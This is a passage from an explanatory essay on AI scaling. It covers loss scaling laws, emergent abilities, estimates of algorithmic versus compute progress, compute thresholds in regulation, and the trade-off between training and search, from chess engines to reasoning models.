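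Liu and colleagues say that this kind of scaling is reaching its limits because adding width has become inefficient. They expect depth to matter more in models with over 70 billion parameters, which their theory does not cover.

Recent work has strengthened the case that the data matter. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated the exponent for training data from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. They adjusted nothing to fit the results, and their predictions closely matched those from networks trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a power law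 from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare, together with some further assumptions.

To predict the benefit of extra compute with any of these theories, one has to know the amount of compute and also how the data vary, how common each skill is, or how the network encodes features. Sharma and Kaplan cite exponents of 0.076 for language and about 0.5 for image classification. With these exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5% for language and 29% for image classification.

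### Whether predicting text leads to intelligence

A scaling law for loss predicts how well a model will guess the next token, which is not obviously the same as how intelligent it will be. The usual argument for connecting them is about compression. A program can store a token to which a model gave probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, and anyone with a copy of the model can recover the text exactly. A loss of 1.94 comes to about 2.8 bits per token. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

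1. A model that predicts text better can compress it into fewer bits.
2. Past a certain point, it can only do so by capturing the processes that produced the text.
3. These processes include arithmetic, physics, and people's beliefs and plans.
4. A model that predicts nearly as well as possible must therefore have something close to general intelligence.

Michaud and colleagues give the example of continuing the text "2534 + 7261 = ". A general rule for addition takes much less space to store than a table of all 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers. Ilya Sutskever has used the example of a detective novel that ends with the murderer's name, which a model can predict reliably only by working it out from the clues.

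The ideal agent AIXI also supports the argument, because its preference for shorter programs makes it in effect an ideal compressor that also chooses actions. Real models provide some evidence too. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) found that Chinchilla, despite learning mainly from text, compressed images and speech better than the standard formats PNG and FLAC, if the size of the model is ignored. Chinchilla is far larger than the files it compressed. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about 30 models and found a correlation of about 0.95 between how well they compressed text and their average scores on 12 benchmarks. As with the general factor, differences in model size and release date could explain much of this correlation.

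One objection is that loss weights every token equally, and few tokens require much thought. The essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* argues that GPT models memorise an enormous number of facts before they learn to reason, because facts reduce the loss a lot and reasoning helps only occasionally. Suppose a kind of reasoning matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0002, whereas the hundredfold increase in compute lowered it by 0.12. A model could therefore get much better at reasoning with almost no change in its loss, or lower its loss considerably by learning more trivia. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that models with the same loss may differ in how well they reason.

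This objection weakens the argument as it applies to real models, all of which are some distance above the floor. It does not refute the claim about a nearly perfect predictor, because such a model would also have to predict the rare tokens correctly.

It is also unclear whether a perfect predictor of human text would be more intelligent than the people who wrote it. A model that perfectly predicts the games of weak chess players will predict their blunders. But predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which the writer never had to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has made the same point with other examples. So learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, but it doesn't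 teach the model to play chess well if the text is full of bad chess. Developers have to get good play from further training or from how they use the model.

### Sudden new abilities

Even if lower loss generally makes a model more capable, particular abilities may not improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply.

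Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. The underlying skill may improve steadily while the score seems to jump suddenly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared.

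This explanation is convincing for many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and someone who wants to know when a model can do accounts needs to know when it gets whole answers right.

Scoring also can't explain every jump. In the artificial dataset of Michaud and colleagues, the loss on each task fell abruptly, even though loss gives partial credit. They found the same pattern for some tokens in real text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites similar evidence from Kangaslahti and colleagues, who measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. Kaplan and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, when they compared loss to economic growth, which can look smooth without showing which inventions produced it.

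Sudden abilities are compatible with the scaling account, since enough small jumps add up to a smooth curve. They are a bigger problem for people who use the account to forecast, because a developer may predict the next model's loss to within a few percent and still not know what the model will be able to do.

### Predicting performance on tasks

Forecasters therefore often try to predict task scores directly, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved in the simple, predictable way on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others it stayed flat, jumped, got worse or followed no clear trend. Small changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could also change the pattern.

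Averages over many tasks are easier to predict because the irregularities partly cancel out. Genewein and colleagues (2026) consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but they note that simple ones sometimes break down and that it is hard to predict how compute will translate into capabilities over the next decade. They think steady exponential growth in compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in the best systems' capabilities.

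Reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily after the initial training, has scaling laws of a different shape. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on such training and fitted an S-shaped curve:

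R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R is the success rate after training with compute C, and it rises from R₀ toward a ceiling of R_max. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to R_max, and b sets how steep the curve is. If b is 1, training with ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times achieves 99%, so further compute adds very little.

Fitted to the early part of a run, the curve predicted the run's later progress well, up to 100,000 processor-hours. Some training methods had higher ceilings than others, and a method that looked better with little compute could end up worse with a lot.

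The reinforcement learning results are awkward for the scaling account in a way that the earlier results are not. In Hestness and colleagues' experiments, a better design mostly reduced the amount of data needed, so a worse design could catch up if it had enough data. In reinforcement learning, a worse method can level off at a success rate that a better one easily exceeds. The ceiling may partly reflect the choice of tasks, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but that does not explain why methods tested on the same tasks have different ceilings.

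### Compute as a local unit of intelligence

The computer scientist Boaz Barak defends a more modest version of the scaling account on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares compute to dollars, which measure wealth imperfectly across countries and centuries, although within one place and time a person with more dollars is generally wealthier. He claims that FLOP are the local unit of intelligence for models with the same general architecture, provided that developers follow the best known practice for scaling compute and data. He does not want a scale that could rank humans, elephants and GPT-4, and doubts that one exists.

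Barak also suggests that neurons are the local unit for animals within a genus, such as *Homo*. This suggestion is weaker, because Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and nobody can test how intelligent they were, as he concedes in reply to a reader.

For language models, the evidence from scaling laws supports him fairly well, but the proviso about best practice matters. Gopher and Chinchilla had similar architectures and used the same compute. By Hoffmann's formula, Gopher's loss was 0.30 above the floor and Chinchilla's was 0.25. Matching Chinchilla by scaling up Gopher in the same proportions would have taken about four times the compute. So within a single architecture, you can tell how good a model is from its training FLOP only if the developer divided them sensibly between model size and data.

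Barak's claim also relied on how developers trained models in 2023. He estimated that the initial training on text used more than 99.9% of training compute, and he argued that it produced the model's intelligence. Later training made the model more useful, much as a driver makes a forklift useful without adding to its strength. He admitted that smaller models with good later training could compete with models trained with about a hundred times as much compute, but he counted this as a difference in usefulness rather than intelligence.

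That distinction is harder to maintain now that developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve difficult problems. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its own chart showed that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as the initial training. The two kinds of training follow different curves, so a FLOP used for one does not necessarily improve the model as much as a FLOP used for the other. Barak's analogy with money would now need an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute within a single model.

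## How much of AI progress comes from computing power

The third premise of the scaling account is that known general methods of search and learning can turn processing into intelligence. We can test this against the history of AI, because researchers have spent seventy years trying both general and specialised methods on increasingly fast computers.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the best-known conclusion from this history in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, and by a large margin. The argument rests on four observations:

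1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run it stops helping and can even hold back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which puts more computation into search and learning.

Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computing. During a single project the available computation hardly changes, so adding human knowledge looks like one of the only ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes so much cheaper that methods that can use more of it overtake those built on human knowledge.

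His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or cylinder-like shapes, and have since replaced them with networks that learn what to look for.

The bitter lesson does not establish the third premise, because it only compares learning and search with hand-built methods. Learning and search could outperform every hand-built alternative and still not be enough for general intelligence. Sutton comes closest to the premise when he writes that they "seem to scale arbitrarily", but he gives no argument that the versions known in 2019 would do so.

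### Human design in the winning methods

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the networks behind the great successes in vision use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. People built this in because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. People also labelled the training pictures, which Brooks thought was another way of putting knowledge into the system. In his view, human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks and labelling the data, and Sutton had left it out when counting what these systems require.

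Brooks is right about the cost, but the kind of design matters. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, relies on attention, a mechanism that calculates how relevant the other available tokens are to each token and draws information from them accordingly. Attention is a human invention, but it contains no facts about grammar, chess or anything else, so it is compatible with Sutton's lesson. It can also replace convolution. In 2020 researchers at Google cut photographs into patches and gave them to a transformer. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures, but slightly better after 300 million, which suggests that built-in knowledge helps most when data are scarce.

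Sutton may also have chosen cases that suit his argument. All four of his fields have a clear measure of success and either a simulator or plenty of recorded examples. A study of twenty years of papers from a leading vision conference, cited in the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, found "a strong adherence" to his principles, but vision was already one of his examples. A fairer test would use fields chosen without regard to how they turned out, including some, such as household robotics, where examples are hard to get.

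Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson, because he thinks they depend too much on human knowledge. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation but learn by imitating what people have written. He wants systems that act and learn from whether they achieved their goals, and he expects such systems to overtake language models eventually. Developers have moved some way towards this by using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, although people still choose most of the tasks.

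### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to measure how much of the progress came from each source. They collected published results on three standard collections of text for models from 2012 to 2023, and 231 models had enough information to use. They then took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues for a model's loss and made each parameter and each token of training data count for more every year. Without the floor, which they mostly left out, the formula becomes:

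L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before, and t is the number of years since a reference date. Algorithms improve at using parameters at rate g and at using data at rate h. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at rate g + h even if physical compute stays the same.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. A separate calculation in the paper attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

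No pair of models in the data shows a saving near 22,000-fold, so the figure depends on extrapolating the trend. New algorithms also tended to arrive together with bigger budgets, which makes their effects hard to separate. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate of improvement could be up to nine times slower.

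The 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same first author but uses a different method. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k·ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

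The estimate ranges from 1 to 50 times a year, mostly because k is uncertain. It is 4 times a year using the Llama 2 family alone and 20 using Llama 3.1. If extra compute contributes less, more of the improvement must come from better algorithms and data.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the index's original scale, and about 0.3 units of that would have happened with no extra compute. This implies that algorithms and data account for slightly more than half of the progress, compared with 5 to 40% in the earlier study. The two studies measure different things over different periods, and I would not put much weight on either estimate.

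Comparing two individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The difference between the two models shows that two companies had different training recipes at the same time.

### Algorithms that need scale

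Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from the transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements combined saved only a factor of 7.9. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

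Experiments with different amounts of compute revealed most of the missing gain. Before transformers, the usual language model was an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its advantage keeps increasing because its loss falls more steeply as compute grows.

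Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the total gain since the LSTM is about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This contradicts Genewein and colleagues, who say that efficiency gains come largely from many small changes. I find the experiments more convincing for language models, but a serious weakness is that the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude of compute.

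If each new algorithm saved the same factor at every scale, an old method could always catch up with a fixed multiple of the compute. When the methods' scaling slopes differ, the old method needs a larger multiple as budgets grow. Even so, the estimate suggests that an LSTM could have matched a good 2023 model with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Grok 4 used. Training it would have been very slow, because an LSTM has to process tokens one after another.

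### Better data

Both explanations may give too much credit to algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold improvement each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for the current rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different.

Better training data could explain much of the rest. The linkpost *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents Beren Millidge's argument that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by separating improvements in models from improvements in data. Their models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and their datasets ranged from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to far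 larger and better filtered collections from 2025. Data accounted for most of the improvement, though they warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant.

This supports Brooks's view, because people decide what goes into the data, and companies pay other people billions of dollars to produce more of it. But computers are taking over some of the work. One way to filter text is to train a second network to predict which pages will improve the model, which is the kind of method Sutton recommends.

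### The danger of effective compute

Forecasters combine all these gains into a measure called effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investments and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The result is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would increase ten billionfold in ten years.

Counting better methods as increases in effective compute is reasonable for forecasting but a bad way to test the scaling account. Suppose somebody invents a method that does with 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 10²⁶. McCarthy would say that a new idea had replaced a hundredfold increase in computing power. A defender of scaling can say that effective compute rose a hundredfold and intelligence rose with it, as predicted.

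The size of effective compute also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison their efficiency doesn't grow at all.

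Defenders of scaling can avoid both problems by making predictions in physical FLOP for a fixed method. Hoffmann and colleagues did this when they made the testable prediction that a model with Chinchilla's proportions would beat Gopher.

### AI that improves its own software

These measurements matter a great deal for forecasts of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software does better research, and progress accelerates without additional hardware. In many models, whether this happens depends on a ratio:

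r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next, and slows down if r is below 1.

Past gains in efficiency came while training compute was also growing. If some of them depended on the extra compute, they overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is probably small. He illustrates it with invented numbers:

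- A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.
- The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times.
- With only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2026 algorithms would have produced a weaker model, which the 2025 algorithms could have matched with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The gain at constant compute is therefore 2.5 times.

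Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, so compute doesn't grow enough between measurements to distort the result much. Estimates that go back to the LSTM are more susceptible to this distortion. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8, and almost all of the gain came from the switch to transformers.

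A small correction can still matter when r is close to the threshold. In Davidson's example, the growth rate falls by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. He asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

Even with correct measurement, another obstacle would remain, because researchers may need a lot of compute to discover good algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a review that found the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. An algorithm that looks useless in a small experiment may be the best one at full scale, and AI researchers without spare computers would have trouble finding it. Better data might get around this problem if AI systems can produce it with little compute.

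### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with under 5% of the parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that Hooker found the same trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

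Training compute, however, depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the Llama model used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴. Falcon therefore has over 22 times the parameters but used only about five times the compute. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, used about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the small Llama model. Falcon is the worse model despite using more compute, which is still good evidence for Hooker, but much less striking than the difference in size.

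Developers also use large models to improve small ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes distillation, in which developers train a small model to match a larger one, for example on text the larger model has written. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, and its own training took only 3% as much compute. Counting the larger model's training compute removes most of the saving. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best large one.

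So Hooker is right that we cannot infer a model's ability from its training compute, especially when comparing models from different years. But the field may still have needed the large models to produce the small ones.

### GPT-5 and the Epoch Capabilities Index

GPT-5, one of the leading models, is the best example for Hooker's side. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On the index's original scale, Ho and colleagues put the capability of GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and that of GPT-5 at 2.65. With their average value of k, getting this improvement from compute alone would take about 28 times the compute.

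The best score on the index as a whole has kept rising, from about 126 on the published scale for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, depending on the period, and found that progress became about 90% faster after April 2024. A point on the index has no fixed meaning, so the speedup is uncertain, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

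GPT-5 is strong evidence against the idea that ability follows the size of the final training run, but weaker evidence against the importance of compute. OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning, which took many experiments to get right, and GPT-5's training compute doesn't include those experiments. GPT-5 also often computes for a long time before it answers.

### The sceptics and the results of 2026

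The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He argued that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, and that AI needed to combine neural networks with explicit manipulation of symbols. If he meant that AI systems would soon stop improving, he was wrong. Genewein and colleagues list results that include a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws that an AI system found in Linux.

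Marcus's argument about the method is stronger. Many of those manuscripts came with proofs in a formal language that an ordinary program can check, and he has argued that models that write and run code are already the hybrids he recommended. In September 2026 he also denied that GPT-6 Astra was general intelligence, and all of these results are compatible with that claim.

Ilya Sutskever made a more careful claim. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. He thought a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. The index can't be used to refute this, since he never predicted that progress would stop. The progress of 2026 seems to have come from a mix of larger budgets, reinforcement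 learning and better data, and I don't think anyone outside the companies can say in what proportions.

Genewein and colleagues think that AI progress might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, with a thousandfold increase in effective compute, but that the current approach might equally reach its natural limits by then.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws nevertheless use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2025 California law puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

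Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail, because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. The estimates of algorithmic progress support her view. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need about 10²⁴ in two years, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ will no longer cover new models with the same ability. A developer can also get under a threshold by distilling a larger model or by letting a smaller one think for longer.

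Regulators use compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. A compute threshold works reasonably well for deciding which models to examine, provided that someone then examines them and keeps updating the threshold. The European Commission can do both, and it can also designate a model below the threshold.

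## Intelligence as search

Sutton's bitter lesson recommends two general methods, learning and search. Search is the older of the two in AI, but the researchers who first built a theory of intelligence around it reached almost the opposite conclusion from Sutton's, that a system shows its intelligence by how much searching it avoids.

A search problem consists of a set of states, the moves that lead from one state to another, and a test for whether a state is a goal. In the fifteen puzzle, numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four tray with one empty square. The states are the roughly ten trillion reachable arrangements, a move slides a tile into the empty square, and the goal is to get the tiles in order. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding what to try next. A simple one for this puzzle is to add up how many squares each tile still has to travel and try arrangements with low totals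 first.

### Newell and Simon's thesis

Two months before Moravec and McCarthy's exchange, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, published their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (Newell and Simon, 1976). They argued that thinking systems solve problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them until one passes the test. If each state leads to B others, looking D steps ahead means considering about B^D states, which soon becomes more than any computer can handle. They held that the task of intelligence is to prevent this exponential growth.

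They gave the example of solving AX + B = CX + D for X. One program could try numbers in turn and check each one. A better program subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. Every step keeps the equation true and brings it closer to the form "X = something", so the program never has to backtrack. The second program searches far less and is plainly more intelligent, so the amount of search cannot be a measure of intelligence.

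Newell and Simon thought a system could cut down its search by generating only promising candidates, recognising familiar patterns, or changing the description of the problem. All three methods depend on the problem having some order that the system can exploit. If the solutions are scattered at random, a searcher may find one sooner by luck, but choosing where to look more intelligently won't help.

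They also set aside machines with practically unlimited resources, which could explore the whole tree however fast it grew and so would not need intelligence in their sense. On this view, computing power and intelligence are partly substitutes, whereas the scaling account treats computing power as the measure of intelligence.

### What extra speed buys in chess

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten half-moves ahead (five by each side) means examining 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, positions. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on brute force and evaluated 200 million positions a second (van der Maas, 2021). Even at that speed, examining all of these positions would take about 160 days.

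Chess programs avoid most of this work by pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then considers a second move. If the first reply it examines wins a rook for the opponent, it can drop the second move without examining the other replies, because they can't make that move any better. Pruning saves the most when the program examines the strongest moves first. With perfect ordering, searching ten half-moves takes only about 2 × 35⁵ positions, or 10⁸, which Deep Blue could examine in half a second.

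A machine s times faster can look log s / log b half-moves further ahead, where b is the number of moves it has to consider at each step. If b is 35, a thousandfold increase in speed adds about two half-moves. Perfect pruning reduces b to about 6, the square root of 35, so the same increase adds about four. But perfect pruning requires considering the best moves first, and a program would already have to know which those are, so real programs use heuristics to guess.

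Human experts prune much more. According to Newell and Simon, grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches before a move, and a master recognises about 50,000 patterns that suggest what to do. They concluded that brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. Deep Blue showed that they had underestimated brute force, although the machine also needed pruning and thousands of hand-tuned rules for judging positions.

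### Judgement and search in AlphaZero

Deep Blue's approach did not work in Go, where a player has around 250 legal moves on each turn and ten half-moves lead to about 10²⁴ positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by using neural networks to choose which moves to examine. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself.

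*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes how AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs an estimate of who is winning and a probability for each move. A tree search uses the probabilities to choose which lines to explore and the estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone, so developers train the network to imitate the search. The improved network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero trained this way over 44 million games of chess.

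| Chess player | Positions examined | Source of judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million a second | Hand-tuned rules | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Stockfish, 2018 | 60 million a second | Hand-tuned rules | Lost to AlphaZero |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | 60,000 a second | Self-play | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| Human grandmaster | About 100 a move | Study and experience | Far weaker than either 2018 program |

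By these figures, DeepMind's program examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish and still won easily. Stockfish's developers learned from this and added a small neural network in 2020. The network slowed the search, but the new version typically won at least ten pairs of games against its predecessor for every pair it lost.

Although AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish, it probably did hundreds of times as much arithmetic each second. Its network performs roughly three billion operations to judge one chess position, while the 2018 version of Stockfish needed only a few thousand. AlphaZero used the extra computation to judge each position better.

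Search still matters a great deal. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in the stronger player's favor. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught Go program, was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. At those ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

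In 2024 DeepMind trained a transformer that plays blitz chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead. It learned from ten million games in which Stockfish had evaluated the available moves. The trained model doesn't search, but Stockfish did a huge amount of searching to produce those evaluations. Judgement can therefore consist of the stored results of search, much as Block's table of conversations stored somebody else's thinking, though the network can also handle positions it has never seen.

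### Trading training for thinking time

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training and search can replace each other. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, because he could adjust the difficulty by changing the board's size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

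Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the win rate is the same if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Perhaps extra compute simply gives a Hex player more strategies to choose from, though he admits that the match could be a coincidence.

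When he then varied the amount of search, he found that each tenfold increase in training compute let a model reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the inference compute. This surprised him, because searching for one good move seems to take much less compute than learning to play well in general. His explanation is that search only has to solve the current position, while training has to prepare the model for every position that might arise.

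Whether extra compute is better used for training or for search depends on how often the model will play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives about 4.1 million FLOP for each position that one of Jones's models examines, or about 260 million for a 64-position search. Suppose this model took 10¹⁵ FLOP to train. Training it with 10¹⁶ instead would save nearly 250 million FLOP a move, which would make up for the extra training after about 37 million moves. More training therefore makes sense for a company with millions of users, but a mathematician with one hard problem would do better to use the compute for search.

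*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar patterns in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Whether these are diminishing returns depends on how playing strength is measured. Elo ratings rise only with the logarithm of compute, as intelligence does in Altman's formula, but by Jones's figures ten times the compute multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. The gains stop at perfect play, and each extra row on the Hex board multiplied the compute needed to reach it by seven.

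### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It may propose an approach, check it, find a mistake and start again, so the same network generates and tests candidates. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an answer of 100 tokens takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 times as much. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel and pick the best or the most common answer.

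In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised its model R1-Zero's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Training therefore added about 55 points, and the extra search added about 16. These figures don't fully separate training from search, because the training also taught the model to reason at much greater length.

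Extra search can take a lot of compute for what it achieves. When OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, the model solved 75.7% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. The gain was about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, although the failure rate fell by about half overall.

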